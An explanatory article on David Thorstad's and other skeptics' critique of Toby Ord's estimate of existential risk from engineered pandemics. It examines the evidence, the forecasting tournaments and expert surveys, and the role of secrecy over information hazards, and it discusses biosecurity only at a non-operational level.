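# David Thorstad and other skeptics of effective altruist estimates of extinction risk from engineered pandemics

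## The estimates in dispute and the case for them

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many of its members think that protecting humanity's long-term future is one of the best ways to do so, and they rank engineered pandemics among the greatest threats to that future. An engineered pandemic begins with a pathogen that people have deliberately modified or designed, whether they release it on purpose or by accident. Several leading figures in the movement put the chance that biological causes will end or permanently cripple humanity by 2100 at roughly 1 to 3 percent. Skeptics, including some who share much of the movement's philosophy, think these estimates lack support, and a few have calculated probabilities many orders of magnitude lower.

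The best-known figure comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. Of the specific threats on his list, only artificial intelligence ranked higher, at 1 in 10. Nuclear war and climate change each got 1 in 1,000. Ord explained the numbers in an interview that Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) published as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation in the same movement. *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, also from 80,000 Hours, cites a lower and much wider range for the chance that a biological catastrophe leads to human extinction within a century, from above 1 in 10,000 to as high as 1 in 100.

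David Thorstad is a philosopher who moved from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute to Vanderbilt University in 2023. His blog, Reflective Altruism, draws on academic research to criticise effective altruism. He is close to effective altruism in his sympathy for consequentialism (the view that the rightness of acts depends on their results) and for maximising expected value, but he doubts that humanity faces high levels of existential risk. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) argues that Ord's chapter on pandemics supports neither of its estimates.

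### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Ord's 1 in 30 and the 1 in 100 from 80,000 Hours are estimates of different things. Extinction is the death of every human. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, such as a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never recover. Ord also dates the catastrophe to when that potential is lost, which may be well before the last deaths.

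Every extinction is an existential catastrophe, so the probability of existential catastrophe is at least as high as that of extinction. It can be much higher, depending on how likely civilisation is to recover from a collapse, and almost nobody has good information about that. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that some people give civilisation a 99.9 percent chance of recovering, while others give it a 90 percent chance of never recovering. If, for illustration, a pandemic has a 3 percent chance of bringing down civilisation everywhere while leaving some people alive, this adds 0.003 percentage points to existential risk on the first view and 2.7 points, most of Ord's figure, on the second. People who agree about all the biology could therefore differ by a factor of 900 on this part of the risk.

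An argument that no pathogen could reach everyone counts against an estimate of extinction risk, but against only part of Ord's estimate, which also covers permanent collapse. Ord thinks most of the risk from natural pandemics comes from such a collapse. He was cautious about how likely collapse is in general, and said he treated it as a real possibility without relying on it entirely.

The time spans differ too. Aird's (2020) database of existential risk estimates lists Ord's figures as running to 2120, while many others stop at 2100. This difference matters less, because at a constant yearly risk, 1 in 30 (3.3 percent) over a hundred years is about 2.7 percent over eighty.

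Ord qualified his estimates in two further ways. First, they account for the response he expected near misses and growing alarm to prompt. Without that response, his total for all existential risks would be about 1 in 3 instead of 1 in 6. Second, the estimates are subjective. He thought it would be almost irresponsible to call a risk serious without saying whether he meant one in a million or something much larger, but he did not expect the pages on each risk to persuade readers of his figure. He meant the estimates to show the right order of magnitude.

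### Ord's argument

Ord starts with natural risk, where the evidence is best. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction had been 1 percent in each century, the chance of surviving them all would be 0.99^2,000, or about two in a billion. He infers from this track record that the total natural extinction risk is probably below 1 in 2,000 per century.

The argument applies imperfectly to pandemics, because people have changed the conditions. In the "Future risks" chapter of *The Precipice*, Ord notes that humans now live in dense cities, keep huge numbers of animals and carry infections between continents by air. They also have vaccines, sanitation and public health agencies, and some live in places that are hard for a disease to reach, such as Antarctic research stations. He can't say whether these changes have raised or lowered the risk overall. But for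 natural pandemics to pose even a 1 percent extinction risk per century, the risk would have to be at least twenty times the old ceiling, which he finds unlikely. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people, and European civilisation recovered.

He does not find this reassuring about engineered pathogens. Natural selection makes a pathogen deadly only to the extent that killing its host helps it spread, whereas a person who wants mass death can aim for it directly. That difference explains most of the gap between the estimates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 30. 80,000 Hours loosely compares this to deaths on the road. Accidents kill far more people than vehicle-ramming attacks, but the attacks make up a disproportionate share of the events with many victims.

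Ord then considers how people could be the source of the danger, beginning with laboratory escapes. In 1971 a Soviet field test of weaponised smallpox infected ten people, three of whom died. In 1978, the year after the last natural case, smallpox escaped from a British laboratory and killed one person. In 2007 the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease in livestock leaked from a British research site through a badly maintained pipe, even though Britain handled the virus at its highest level of biosecurity. The authorities renewed the site's licence, and two weeks later the virus leaked again. Ord concludes that even the highest containment level is not good enough for work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic as bad as that of 1918 or worse.

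A repeat of 1918 would still fall far short of an existential catastrophe, as Ord accepts. He told Wiblin and colleagues that not much of his estimate comes from gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly to study it, because the resulting pathogens are somewhat worse than the wild strains, not thousands of times worse. The escapes are therefore best read as evidence that a far worse pathogen, if someone made one, might not stay contained.

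The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons program in history, with more than a dozen secret laboratories and 9,000 scientists, and reportedly stockpiled over 20 tons of smallpox and plague. It kept the program going for almost twenty years after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Ord knows of no evidence that anyone in the program tried to build a weapon against the whole of humanity, but he worries that the logic of deterrence could push a superpower or a rogue state that way, since a threat to destroy everyone might keep enemies from attacking. His book gives this idea one sentence, and later a question about terrorists or a rogue state who might try to build such a weapon for extortion or deterrence. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, pointed out to him that a state would presumably try quite hard not to infect its own people, and Ord agreed.

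Biological weapons have killed rather few people, which is a difficulty for these estimates. Ord raises it himself and allows that the weapons may be unreliable, or that the practical know-how may be much harder to acquire than one would expect from the published science. He also offers a statistical explanation. Deaths from wars and terrorist attacks seem to follow a power law, a distribution in which each tenfold rise in an event's size cuts its frequency by the same factor, so that very large events remain possible. Two world wars account for most of the war deaths of the past century, and a single day in 2001 for most American deaths from terrorism. Anyone who had averaged over the years before those events would have badly underestimated the danger. This is a good reason not to treat a record of few deaths as proof of safety, but it does not by itself establish the probability of an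 event that kills billions.

Ord puts more weight on the spread of biotechnology. The Human Genome Project took thirteen years and, by his account, 500 million dollars to read one human genome; fifteen years later a laboratory could do it for under 1,000 dollars. Students at a science competition have used techniques from the past decade within two years of their first use anywhere. As the number of capable people grows, so does the chance that one of them wants to do enormous harm. If *N* people have the means and each has a small independent probability *p* of wanting to use them, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in a hundred million, a number chosen only for illustration, that chance is 1 in 100,000 with a thousand capable people and nearly 10 percent with ten million. The formula assumes that people's ability to do harm is unrelated to their desire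 to do it, and it gives the chance that a willing person exists, not the chance that such a person succeeds.

Ord cites Aum Shinrikyo as evidence that some people want to destroy humanity. This Japanese cult had several thousand members, some of them trained in chemistry and biology. It killed 22 people in attacks with nerve agents, and tried but failed to turn anthrax into a weapon. Thorstad says Ord's claim that the cult sought to destroy humanity is false.

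Ord guessed that small groups contribute more than states to the 1 in 30 risk over the century as a whole, though they are currently the least capable actors on his list. His estimate is therefore mostly a forecast about the technology of later decades, and he said he did not really think such a catastrophe could happen the following year.

Gregory Lewis makes a more guarded argument about how far the technology might go in *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* (2020), which he wrote for 80,000 Hours while a biosecurity researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He points out that evolution has produced only a tiny fraction of the biology that is possible, and that engineers have already made enzymes that catalyse reactions no natural enzyme does. He thinks it would be optimistic to assume that the unexplored part holds only familiar dangers. In December 2024 a group of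 38 scientists described one unfamiliar danger when they warned against creating mirror bacteria, organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life and which might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Nobody can make them yet, but some of the scientists who gave the warning had been working toward making them. The warning is the most concrete support so far for the claim that biology permits something much worse than the historical plagues.

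Lewis called every line of evidence for the danger equivocal, and he reported substantial skepticism among experts. 80,000 Hours likewise grants that carrying out a biological attack remains very difficult in practice, that many past weapons programs struggled with it, and that advances in biotechnology probably do more to expand what is possible in principle than to remove these obstacles. The most persuasive argument for high estimates is that the past is a poor guide, but Ord relied on his own judgment to get from there to 1 in 30, rather than 1 in 300 or 1 in 3,000.

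### Attackers with no use for a small attack

If small groups are the main danger, their record so far looks like strong evidence against the high figures. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pathogens that spread unnoticed, discussed this record in 2023 on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The deadliest terrorist attack, on September 11, 2001, killed about 3,000 people. By his count, the deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group was the anthrax mailing later that year, which killed five. Kaufman still thinks the world is on course for a time when one such attack could kill everyone, though he acknowledges that this is a strong claim.

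Kaufman expects the knowledge, talent, motivation and resources needed for a catastrophic attack to keep falling. More graduate students acquire the relevant skills each year, and AI models may come to supply what an attacker lacks. Ord's argument is similar, but Kaufman also considers attackers who believe, out of concern for animals, nature or the sum of suffering, that the world would be better without humans. He thinks this belief is uncommon but not that rare. A modest attack can serve terrorists, who use fear as a political tool, but for these people it would cause misery without bringing their goal any closer. They would act only once killing everyone became possible, so they would be missing from any list of past attacks. He suspects that some would be careful and technically able, and could work in secret for years.

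This does weaken the inference from five deaths to a negligible risk, because a count of attacks by one kind of person is little evidence about another kind who had no reason to try. It also makes the claim hard to check, because the past record would be equally quiet whether the future held many such people or none. Kaufman doesn't estimate how many there are or how probable the outcome is. His argument also depends on the means of attack improving faster than the defences against it, and he believes that screening orders for genetic material, early detection and better protective equipment could lower the risk a good deal.

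### Whether the estimates have moved

In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), Ord repeated his estimate of 1 in 30 for pandemics and said that none of his figures had "moved that far". He thought climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, but he saw no clear overall direction for pandemics. Covid-19 had exposed weak institutions, and he found the biodefence spending that followed disappointing. But several vaccines were ready within a year, when experts had expected them to take at least two, and he was excited by new ways of detecting pathogens and cleaning indoor air. He thought language models sped up a spread of biological skill that was already under way. Because he rounds most of his figures to the nearest factor of ten, his opinion could change a fair amount without changing the published number.

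In the same talk, he named gain-of-function research as one of the sources of extreme pandemics that had concerned him most when he wrote the book. This seems to conflict with his 2020 remark that little of the risk comes from it. The two statements are consistent only if an extreme pandemic can be very bad and still leave humanity's future intact.

80,000 Hours has changed the evidence it relies on. Lewis knew of only one relevant survey of experts when writing the 2020 report. That survey, from 2008, gave a median estimate of a 2 percent chance that the single biggest engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, and Lewis advised readers to give it little weight. 80,000 Hours now regards a later forecasting tournament as perhaps the best source. The tournament's median estimates of extinction risk, across experienced forecasters and specialists, ranged from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100.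 The low end is one fifth of the 1 in 10,000 in the 80,000 Hours guide's own summary. A footnote to the guide still lists Ord's 3 percent, along with a rival estimate of 0.0002 percent over the same period, and the reading list includes Thorstad's posts for the skeptical side.

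## Thorstad's argument that the estimates lack support

Thorstad spent Parts 2 to 8 of *Exaggerating the risks* on climate change and AI, and turned to biology in Part 9. He had trouble getting effective altruists to tell him what the threat was, so he began with the case against it. Parts 9 to 11 give about a dozen reasons for doubt. Part 12 examines estimates by the researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. In Part 13, published on 29 December 2023, he goes through the pandemic chapter of *The Precipice* argument by argument.

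In that last post, Thorstad repeats several earlier doubts. Disease has caused only one confirmed extinction of a mammal, a species of rat on Christmas Island. Measures such as distancing may have cut Covid-19 cases in Wuhan and Hubei by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020. The Soviet weapons program fell well short of its goals, and scholars of synthetic biology consider much of the talk of mass-casualty attacks a myth. He also claims that most experts agree with him, which several readers disputed.

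His argument against Ord then runs roughly as follows:

1. A 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics is an extraordinary claim.
2. There are already many reasons to doubt it.
3. Anyone who makes such a claim in the face of such doubts owes detailed and strong arguments.
4. Ord gives few detailed arguments, and those he gives fall a good deal short.

Ord has therefore not adequately supported his estimate. This conclusion is about his reasons, and it could be true even if the real risk were 1 in 30.

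### Natural pandemics and laboratory escapes

Thorstad thinks even Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics needs defending. Probabilities can be far smaller, such as 1 in 10 billion, and he thinks most events carry an existential risk of that size or less. He doubts that anyone believes 10,000 reruns of Covid-19 would produce a single existential catastrophe.

Steven Byrnes, commenting on the EA Forum copy of Thorstad's post, found this test very misleading because Covid-19 killed far fewer than 5 percent of the people it infected, and the worry is about much deadlier natural pandemics. Byrnes suggested imagining 10,000 natural pandemics of every sort, then asking how many would kill more than half of those infected, or more than 90 percent, and what would happen next. Byrnes didn't claim to know the answers. Vasco Grilo, another EA Forum writer, agreed that these were the right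 questions and took Thorstad's complaint to be that Ord had not addressed them.

Both of them seem to be right. Rerunning Covid-19 is a bad test, but Ord's chapter doesn't supply a better one. His upper bound of 1 in 2,000 per century is as compatible with a risk of 1 in 10 million as with a risk of 1 in 10,000. Thorstad also finds nothing in the chapter on how likely a permanent collapse is, though Ord attributes most of the natural risk to such a collapse.

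Thorstad accepts that pathogens have escaped from laboratories but denies that this supports Ord's estimate, since the dispute is not about pandemics like that of 1918. He says that if the case rests on Ord's added words "or worse", those words only state Ord's view. He contrasts Ord's concern with a thousand-page report on gain-of-function research that the US government commissioned in 2014. The report does not mention existential risk, and the largest casualty figure it models is 80 million, about 1 percent of the people now alive. This objection weakens Ord's chapter more than his estimate of 1 in 30, since he has said that little of that figure comes from such research. But without the escapes, the case for the estimate depends almost entirely on deliberate attacks.

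### Weapons programs and do-it-yourself biology

Ord gives the Soviet program's number of scientists, tonnage and accidents, but Thorstad was disappointed that he left out how far the program fell short. Thorstad quotes a weapons expert who concluded that in twenty years the Soviets never developed a biological weapon that would change the outcome of a war, or even of a battle.

A commenter called Larks replied that the most dangerous work would presumably have been the most secret, and so wasn't sure how much to conclude from this. The expert had similarly cautioned that nobody outside the program fully knows what it was. Secrecy makes the verdict less certain, but it doesn't support a high estimate. Neither side pointed out that the expert was judging military usefulness. An army wants a weapon it can aim and control, and a pathogen that spread everywhere wouldn't meet that standard but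 might still cause a catastrophe.

Ord's suggestion about deterrence requires both that someone can make a pathogen able to cause an existential catastrophe this century and that states would want one. Thorstad points out that states already have a much more targeted deterrent in nuclear weapons. He argues that a single sentence is not enough support for Ord's suggestion, though he doesn't say it is wrong. That seems fair, but it weakens Ord's case less than it might, because Ord attributes more of the century's risk to small groups than to states.

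Much therefore depends on the spread of biotechnology to amateurs and small laboratories. Thorstad cites David Sarpong and colleagues, who complained of alarmist headlines about do-it-yourself science and, he reports, found little empirical support for them. He also cites Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who expected any bioterrorist attack to involve an imperfect strain, crudely spread, and to cause far fewer casualties than the usual scenarios assume.

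Byrnes also replied that Ord's estimate runs to the end of the century, and that do-it-yourself biology may be much more dangerous in 2085 than in 2023. Even if that were certain, he argued, there could be no empirical support for it yet. He made the same point about the Soviet program, which had only the science of its day. Grilo thought present evidence could still help a little, for example if one extrapolated from how the number of laboratory accidents has varied with the cost of reading DNA. He added that vaccines and protective equipment will improve as well, and that Ord's figure still struck him as "very ad hoc and opaque".

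Peeter Laas, who has a doctorate in gene technology and spent 13 years on the biotechnology advisory board of an EU country, thought a lone attacker could cause at most a regional incident. He argued that the Soviet Union had needed tons of material and that an attacker would need a large, sophisticated delivery system. Kaufman replied that a contagious disease spreads by itself. He is right that contagion reduces the amount of material needed, but the attacker would still have to obtain the pathogen, and it is harder to judge how difficult that would be. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Abi Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience. They gave her nine reasons why biological weapons are rare, and the interviews persuaded her that the weapons are difficult to make.

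Kallenborn and Ackerman, two specialists in terrorism, judge in *Existential Terrorism* (2023) that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term. But they think terrorists might be capable of an existential attack with a microbe "at some point in the not-too-distant future", and they cite a US National Academies study which accepted that most, if not all, of the obstacles to making dangerous pathogens could fall in time. This fits Byrnes's objection well, because evidence about today's amateurs supports a low estimate for the next decade or so but is much less informative about the 2080s. Byrnes's point also leaves Ord without evidence about the 2080s, even though Ord gave a numerical estimate that covers them.

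### Did Aum Shinrikyo want everyone dead?

Thorstad thinks the research record so plainly contradicts Ord's claim about Aum Shinrikyo's aims that he finds it hard to understand why Ord repeats it.

Kallenborn and Ackerman give some support to each of them. They use Aum as their opening example of "existential terrorism", which they define as an attempt to cause human extinction or at least a global collapse of civilisation. But they say the cult's goal was an apocalyptic war from which its leader, Asahara Shoko, would emerge as a new Christ. They place Aum among groups that want to destroy a corrupt world to make way for a better one. Many members of such groups expect a chosen few to survive and rebuild, though others accept that all physical life will end.

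Other accounts of Aum's beliefs are similarly mixed. *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* records an early hope that the movement could save the world, followed in 1989 by books that prophesied its destruction. An EBSCO reference article describes Asahara preparing his followers to take over the government of Japan after a series of battles, but also mentions a cosmic cycle that would begin once humanity had ceased to exist. On balance Thorstad seems right that Aum did not aim at extinction, since Asahara's plan to govern required survivors. A commenter called JWS, who sharply criticised Thorstad's claims about experts, thought his argument succeeded on this point. If Ord meant the end of civilisation as it now exists, his description is closer to the truth. A better example for Ord might have been RISE, a radical environmental group that, according to Kallenborn and Ackerman, wanted to kill everyone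 except a small enlightened group who would repopulate the Earth.

Thorstad's more important reply to the example is that Ord needed to show that biotechnology will give such people the means, and evidence of their motive doesn't show that. Kallenborn and Ackerman would readily grant the motive, since they think it nearly certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people want to exterminate humanity. They take some comfort in how much harder an existential attack is for one person than for a group. A group needs a shared belief that everyone should die, and few ideologies supply one. To the extent that an attack requires a group, then, a growing number of trained individuals is less alarming than Ord's argument suggests.

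### From "unsupported" to "low"

Caleb P., another commenter, sympathised with the post but thought Thorstad had made the same mistake as Ord by calling 1 in 30 extremely high without justifying that or suggesting a different estimate. Joshua Blake pointed to the passage where Thorstad says that the experts' skepticism and the dozen reasons for doubt raise the standard Ord has to meet. Caleb P. reread the post, found it more reasonable and apologised for missing this, but still couldn't see what evidence Ord had failed to take into account. He would have liked a starting probability, the arguments that should change it, and a final figure, though on reflection he thought this was too much to ask. Thorstad referred him to Parts 9 to 11.

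The request was a good one, though, because showing that an argument for a high risk fails does not show that the risk is low. Someone who rejects a bad argument should return to whatever they believed before they heard it. The debate should therefore be about the prior, which is the probability someone gives a claim before weighing the specific evidence for it.

Thorstad accepts this. In a February 2025 interview with a bioethics podcast, which Pierson and Gibert published as *David Thorstad*, he said that by "extraordinary" he just means implausible, and that his disagreement with effective altruists is entirely about priors. He said that when he talks with them, they usually agree within an hour that there isn't much evidence for claims such as existential risk from AI. He calls the claims crazy, they call them plausible, and neither side has further reasons to give.

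On pandemics, Thorstad also told the interviewers that many species last for millions of years and that disease has almost no record of wiping out mammals. Humans are numerous and spread out, they can make vaccines, and some of them live on nuclear submarines. This is decent evidence about the risk of extinction from natural disease, though it may be a little weaker than it seems, since a disease that wiped out a species long ago would seldom leave proof. It is less good evidence about permanent collapse or engineered pathogens.

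How much evidence it takes to support an estimate of 1 in 30 depends heavily on the starting probability. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a claim after new evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Moving from 1 in 10,000, Ord's figure for natural pandemics, to 1 in 30 requires a ratio of about 345. Starting from 1 in 1,000 requires a ratio of about 34. Nothing in Ord's chapter seems to be evidence with a ratio of 345. But he would say that deliberate design makes the natural rate the wrong place to start, and critics can't use the natural rate to show that he is wrong about that.

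Thorstad's second argument for a low estimate is that asteroids, volcanoes, climate change and nuclear war each looked like a possible cause of extinction until people studied them closely. Effective altruists then put more of their concern into risks that nobody can measure well, a habit he calls "regression to the inscrutable". He thinks that people should instead become less confident in the remaining risks too. Gibert compared this to an author who is sure that a 50-sentence book contains at least one error. If 49 of the sentences turn out to be true, Gibert suggested, the author should become more suspicious of the last one. Thorstad answered that this works only if one already knows there is an error. Nobody knows that something will destroy humanity this century, so he thinks the total estimate should fall each time a risk is discounted.

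Thorstad is right about total extinction risk, but his inference is weaker for pandemics, because the rarity of large asteroids isn't evidence about biology. The poor record of people who predict doom is still a reason to trust them less about pandemics, but it can't be used to estimate the risk.

Thorstad is reluctant to give an estimate of his own. In an EA Forum comment, he explained that he leaves his personal probabilities out of his academic papers because he doesn't think he has given adequate grounds for them. That is consistent with his criticism of other estimates, but it makes it hard to tell how far apart the two sides are. Part 13 calls the effective altruists' figures for biorisk "a bit too high". Gibert reminded him that he had once said, when pressed, that he would put total existential risk a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's 1 in 6, or roughly 1 in 600. The same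 reduction would take Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics to 1 in 3,000. Thorstad has not endorsed that figure, but it is well within the range that 80,000 Hours cites for extinction from biological causes.

Thorstad still thinks pandemics are important, and he credits effective altruists with warning about them before Covid-19, when few others did. But he argues that once the estimate of existential risk is lowered, preventing malaria may do more good than preventing pandemics.

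### Secrecy and deference

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information, such as details that would help an attacker. Thorstad says that high-ranking effective altruists, including some who work in biosecurity, cited this risk when they refused to tell him what the threat was. He suggested, without success, that they take it to a government health agency or the CIA for independent evaluation. He says one of them understood that he could not believe them without a detailed argument, and accepted that.

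There is a serious case for their silence, because the details that would convince a skeptic are often the ones that would help an attacker, and nobody can take back an idea once it is public. If Kaufman is right that some would-be attackers are waiting until they can kill everyone, publishing a vivid and credible scenario might give them what they lack.

Thorstad's failure to find a detailed argument for a high risk is also weaker evidence that the risk is low if the people who have such an argument would keep it secret. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the risk is high. If it is high, a convincing public argument has an 80 percent chance of appearing, and if it is low, none will appear. Finding no such argument should lower their estimate to about 17 percent. If secrecy cuts the 80 percent to 10, their estimate should fall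 only to about 47 percent.

The same secrecy leaves outsiders with no reason to accept a high figure, because they have to rely on the judgment of people whose reasoning they can't inspect. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that any forecast mixes truth, random noise and the shared biases of the forecaster's community, and that effective altruists have been talking each other into positions. His suggestion about the CIA was a good one because confidential review would let somebody outside the community check the argument without making it public. There may be reasons to refuse, since agencies leak and a government might become interested in the weapon. But if people decline both publication and private review, others have little reason to defer to them.

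Biosecurity workers in the movement write publicly about the risk. One series, which begins with *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, sets out its author's views on where the danger comes from and what to do about it. The author says the goal is to share a worldview rather than to persuade skeptics, but Thorstad has been asking for a case that tries to persuade them.

### Mirror bacteria as a named threat

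A year after Part 13, the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria did try to persuade skeptics. In May 2025, the biologist Kevin Esvelt quoted to the California State Assembly their central claim that they could not rule out "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species", including humans (Esvelt, 2025). *Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology* points out that this claim concerns only mirror-image bacteria that live on organic matter. Mirror viruses are very unlikely to be a threat, partly because they could not use ordinary cells to reproduce.

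The warning about mirror bacteria meets Thorstad's demand for a named threat. The scientists described the organism and explained why it might be so harmful, and anyone can check their reasoning. *Biological risk from the mirror world* cites experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger certain immune responses. It also stresses that the danger is a prediction, and that mirror bacteria might pose a much smaller threat, or none. A writer for The Connected Ideas Project found the detailed case compelling but still hesitated, because it sounded like "the same existential warning, just updated for 2025".

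The mirror life episode is awkward for both sides. Some people told Thorstad that they couldn't discuss the threat, yet scientists chose to discuss mirror life, a possible existential threat, publicly and at length. Those people may have had a different threat in mind. Scientists can also discuss a threat openly without disclosing everything. *Gap consolidation of the mirror life evidence base* (Fady, Winthrope and colleagues, 2026) lists questions that researchers can study without making mirror life any easier to create.

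The danger was not obvious even to experts, which is a problem for Thorstad's argument. A survey of biologists' worries in 2023 would probably have missed it, so their lack of alarm at the time was weaker evidence of safety than he supposed. In the interview published two months after the warning, he still said he had tried and failed to find "some semblance of an argument" for existentially catastrophic pandemics. He has since been writing a book, *Beyond Longtermism*, which he described to Haimes in October 2025 as a collection of overlapping challenges to longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a top priority.

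Effective altruists now treat mirror bacteria as a leading example. ASB (2025), in *The Four Pillars*, uses them to argue that biological risks are more severe than most people have realized, and says the worst case could be existential. But saying that one "cannot rule out" such an outcome doesn't give its probability. To derive an estimate anywhere near 1 in 30 from mirror bacteria, someone would have to estimate the chance that anyone makes them despite the warning, that they then escape or someone releases them, and that they prove as destructive as the scientists fear.

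## What experts believe and how AI has changed their forecasts

Thorstad's case against Ord depends partly on what experts believe. In Part 13, Thorstad wrote that "most experts are deeply skeptical of Ord's claim". He had already concluded in Part 10 that experts widely believe the existential risk from biology this century to be quite low. When a reader on the EA Forum questioned this, he replied that he thought it was uncontroversial. He may well be right about what experts believe, but his evidence doesn't establish it.

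### The experts Thorstad cites

The reader, ClimateDoc, had looked up the evidence in Part 10 and found two papers with seven authors in total, plus a panel of four experts that one of those authors had convened. JWS wanted to know how many experts Thorstad had counted, and out of how many. JWS also found "quite low" too vague, since it could describe 3.3 percent.

Thorstad's main source is Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*. They had spent years at meetings on biosecurity and on synthetic biology, a field that tries to make living things easier to engineer. They also reviewed documents and discussed a draft at a one-day workshop with 23 scientists, policy experts, journalists and social scientists, mostly from Britain. They studied how people talk about the threat and did not poll them on what they believe. They called five common assumptions "myths",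 but said they were not implying that the assumptions were false or arguing that there was no threat. They objected to people presenting speculation about the future as if it described the present or the next few years. They wrote about near-term bioterrorism, so Byrnes's point about the 2080s applies to them too.

The paper gives some reason to doubt Thorstad's claim. Jefferson and colleagues call the view they criticise the "dominant narrative" in policy circles, and cite leading synthetic biologists, American biosecurity experts and government bodies as examples. If alarm was dominant, the skeptics were presumably a minority, at least among those who spoke up. But this doesn't show that the majority agreed with Ord, because people can be alarmed about terrorism without believing it threatens extinction. The other paper, by Sarpong and colleagues, is about amateur biology, so it is little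 help in judging what specialists think about states or professional laboratories.

Thorstad found one specialist who agreed with him, the gene technologist Peeter Laas. Laas could not see the risk of existential catastrophe from biology coming near 1 percent by 2100 unless people needlessly spread dangerous pathogens and the facilities for handling them. He thought research on countermeasures was the main thing raising the risk, and cited the 2001 anthrax letters, whose strain came from a US Army laboratory. He also complained that the United States had spent 40 to 50 billion dollars on anthrax research since then. Thorstad asked him to say publicly that the experts were skeptical.

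Kaufman answered that Laas was criticizing work that effective altruists don't do. Those he had talked to generally thought that growing dangerous pathogens to study them was harmful and should stop, and he knew of none who thought the anthrax money was well spent. The two men seem to agree more about that research than about the size of the risk. Laas's "unless" also matters, because the research he objects to is already going on. One commenter who joined a thread to support its argument is weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

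### The 2022 tournament

JWS's more serious complaint concerned a forecasting tournament that Thorstad cited in Part 11. Thorstad reported that superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions, lowered their median estimate of the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 from 0.1 percent to 0.01 percent. He did not mention that the tournament's biology specialists raised theirs from 0.7 percent to 1 percent. The complaint is fair, because Thorstad was making a claim about experts but quoted the group with no special expertise in the subject.

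But the specialists' answer is also weak evidence. Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute report that the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Only 14 of the experts specialised in biological risk, and eight of those were graduate students. Seven of the 14 answered the final survey, so their median is one person's answer. The institute did check that the changes were not due to people dropping out.

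The institute had recruited some of the experts through the EA Forum and through organisations that work on existential risk. About 42 percent of all the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. When a reader asked about this, the institute said it expected its specialists to be more worried than, say, people attending a conference on global health security. It also said it was unclear how to draw a representative sample of biorisk experts.

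Nobody can check why the specialists' estimate rose, because they gave no reasons for it. Forecasters wrote down their reasons and argued in teams on most questions, but the institute kept extinction by pathogen out of those discussions because of information hazards and asked about it only in surveys before and after the tournament. Specialists and superforecasters gave fairly similar answers to the narrower questions that the teams did discuss, such as laboratory escapes and the use of biological weapons, so it is odd that their extinction estimates differed by a factor of 100. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates to the particular ways extinction could happen, or that the specialists were thinking of other ways, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

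JWS did not think the gap between 1 percent and Ord's 3.3 percent was large enough to count as deep skepticism. There may not even be a gap, because the tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, while Ord's figure also covers permanent collapse. The superforecasters are certainly deep skeptics, since their estimate is over 300 times lower than Ord's. It also helps Thorstad that every group in the tournament, including the specialists, thought biology less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Ord, by contrast, rates the risk from engineered pandemics more than thirty times higher than the risk from nuclear war.

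*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats these forecasts as the "gold standard" for the future risk of biological catastrophe and probably the best in the world, though not necessarily correct. They may be the best, but mostly because there are so few alternatives.

### Two later surveys

Sabra and colleagues, in *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology, artificial intelligence, and diverging threats* (2026), invited 25 very experienced biosecurity experts to take part, and 13 did. Seven participants considered themselves highly knowledgeable about weapons made with synthetic biology. The group was significantly concerned about engineered pathogens and slightly more concerned about natural ones. Their level of concern can't be converted into a probability of extinction. It also doesn't contradict Ord's view that engineered pandemics are the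 far greater *existential* risk, since natural outbreaks happen all the time and can be terrible without threatening humanity's future.

The largest study is *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), by Williams, Righetti and colleagues. They asked 46 experts in biosecurity and laboratory biology, most with doctorates, and 22 top generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also asked how large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would change that likelihood. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3 percent a year. This rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

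The researchers recruited these experts for their experience, not for their interest in existential risk, which is a clear improvement on the tournament. But only about 3 percent of the about 1,500 experts they approached finished the survey. The researchers had warned them that it would take 5 to 15 hours, and people who spend that long forecasting AI-assisted epidemics probably take the subject more seriously than their colleagues do.

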